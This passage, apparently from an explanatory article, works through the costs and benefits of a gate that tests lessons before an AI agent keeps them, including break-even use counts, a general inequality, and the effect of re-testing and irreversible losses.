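The gate breaks even at about 15 uses per lesson. With 10 uses it loses $140, and with 30 it gains $380. Ignoring the lost lessons would lower the break-even estimate to 12.5 uses.

More generally, let *w* be the share of candidates that are wrong, *a* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate. Let *H* be the total harm that a wrong lesson would do, *B* the total benefit of a right one and *c* the cost of testing a candidate. The gate is worth having when

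*w*(1 − *a*)*H* > (1 − *w*)*rB* + *c*.

Whether the gate is worth using depends heavily on the share of wrong candidates. If only 5 of the 100 lessons were wrong and the gate had the same error rates, it would reject four wrong lessons and about 14 right ones. The break-even point would be about 460 uses. If fewer than about 4.5% were wrong, the gate would lose money however often the agent used its lessons, because the right lessons it rejected would have been worth more than the harm it prevented.

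More thorough testing also has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile. With FGSE's 80 runs per candidate and the same error rates, testing in the original example would break even at about 154 uses. A designer can reserve such tests for lessons the agent is likely to use often.

Whether the gate is worth its cost also depends on the other safeguards. If re-testing removed every wrong lesson after five uses, the gate could prevent at most $160 of harm, less than the $400 it costs. But re-testing can't reverse what the agent has already done. If one of the 16 wrong lessons would have caused an irreversible $500 loss on its first use, the gate would pay for itself even if the agent rarely used the rest.
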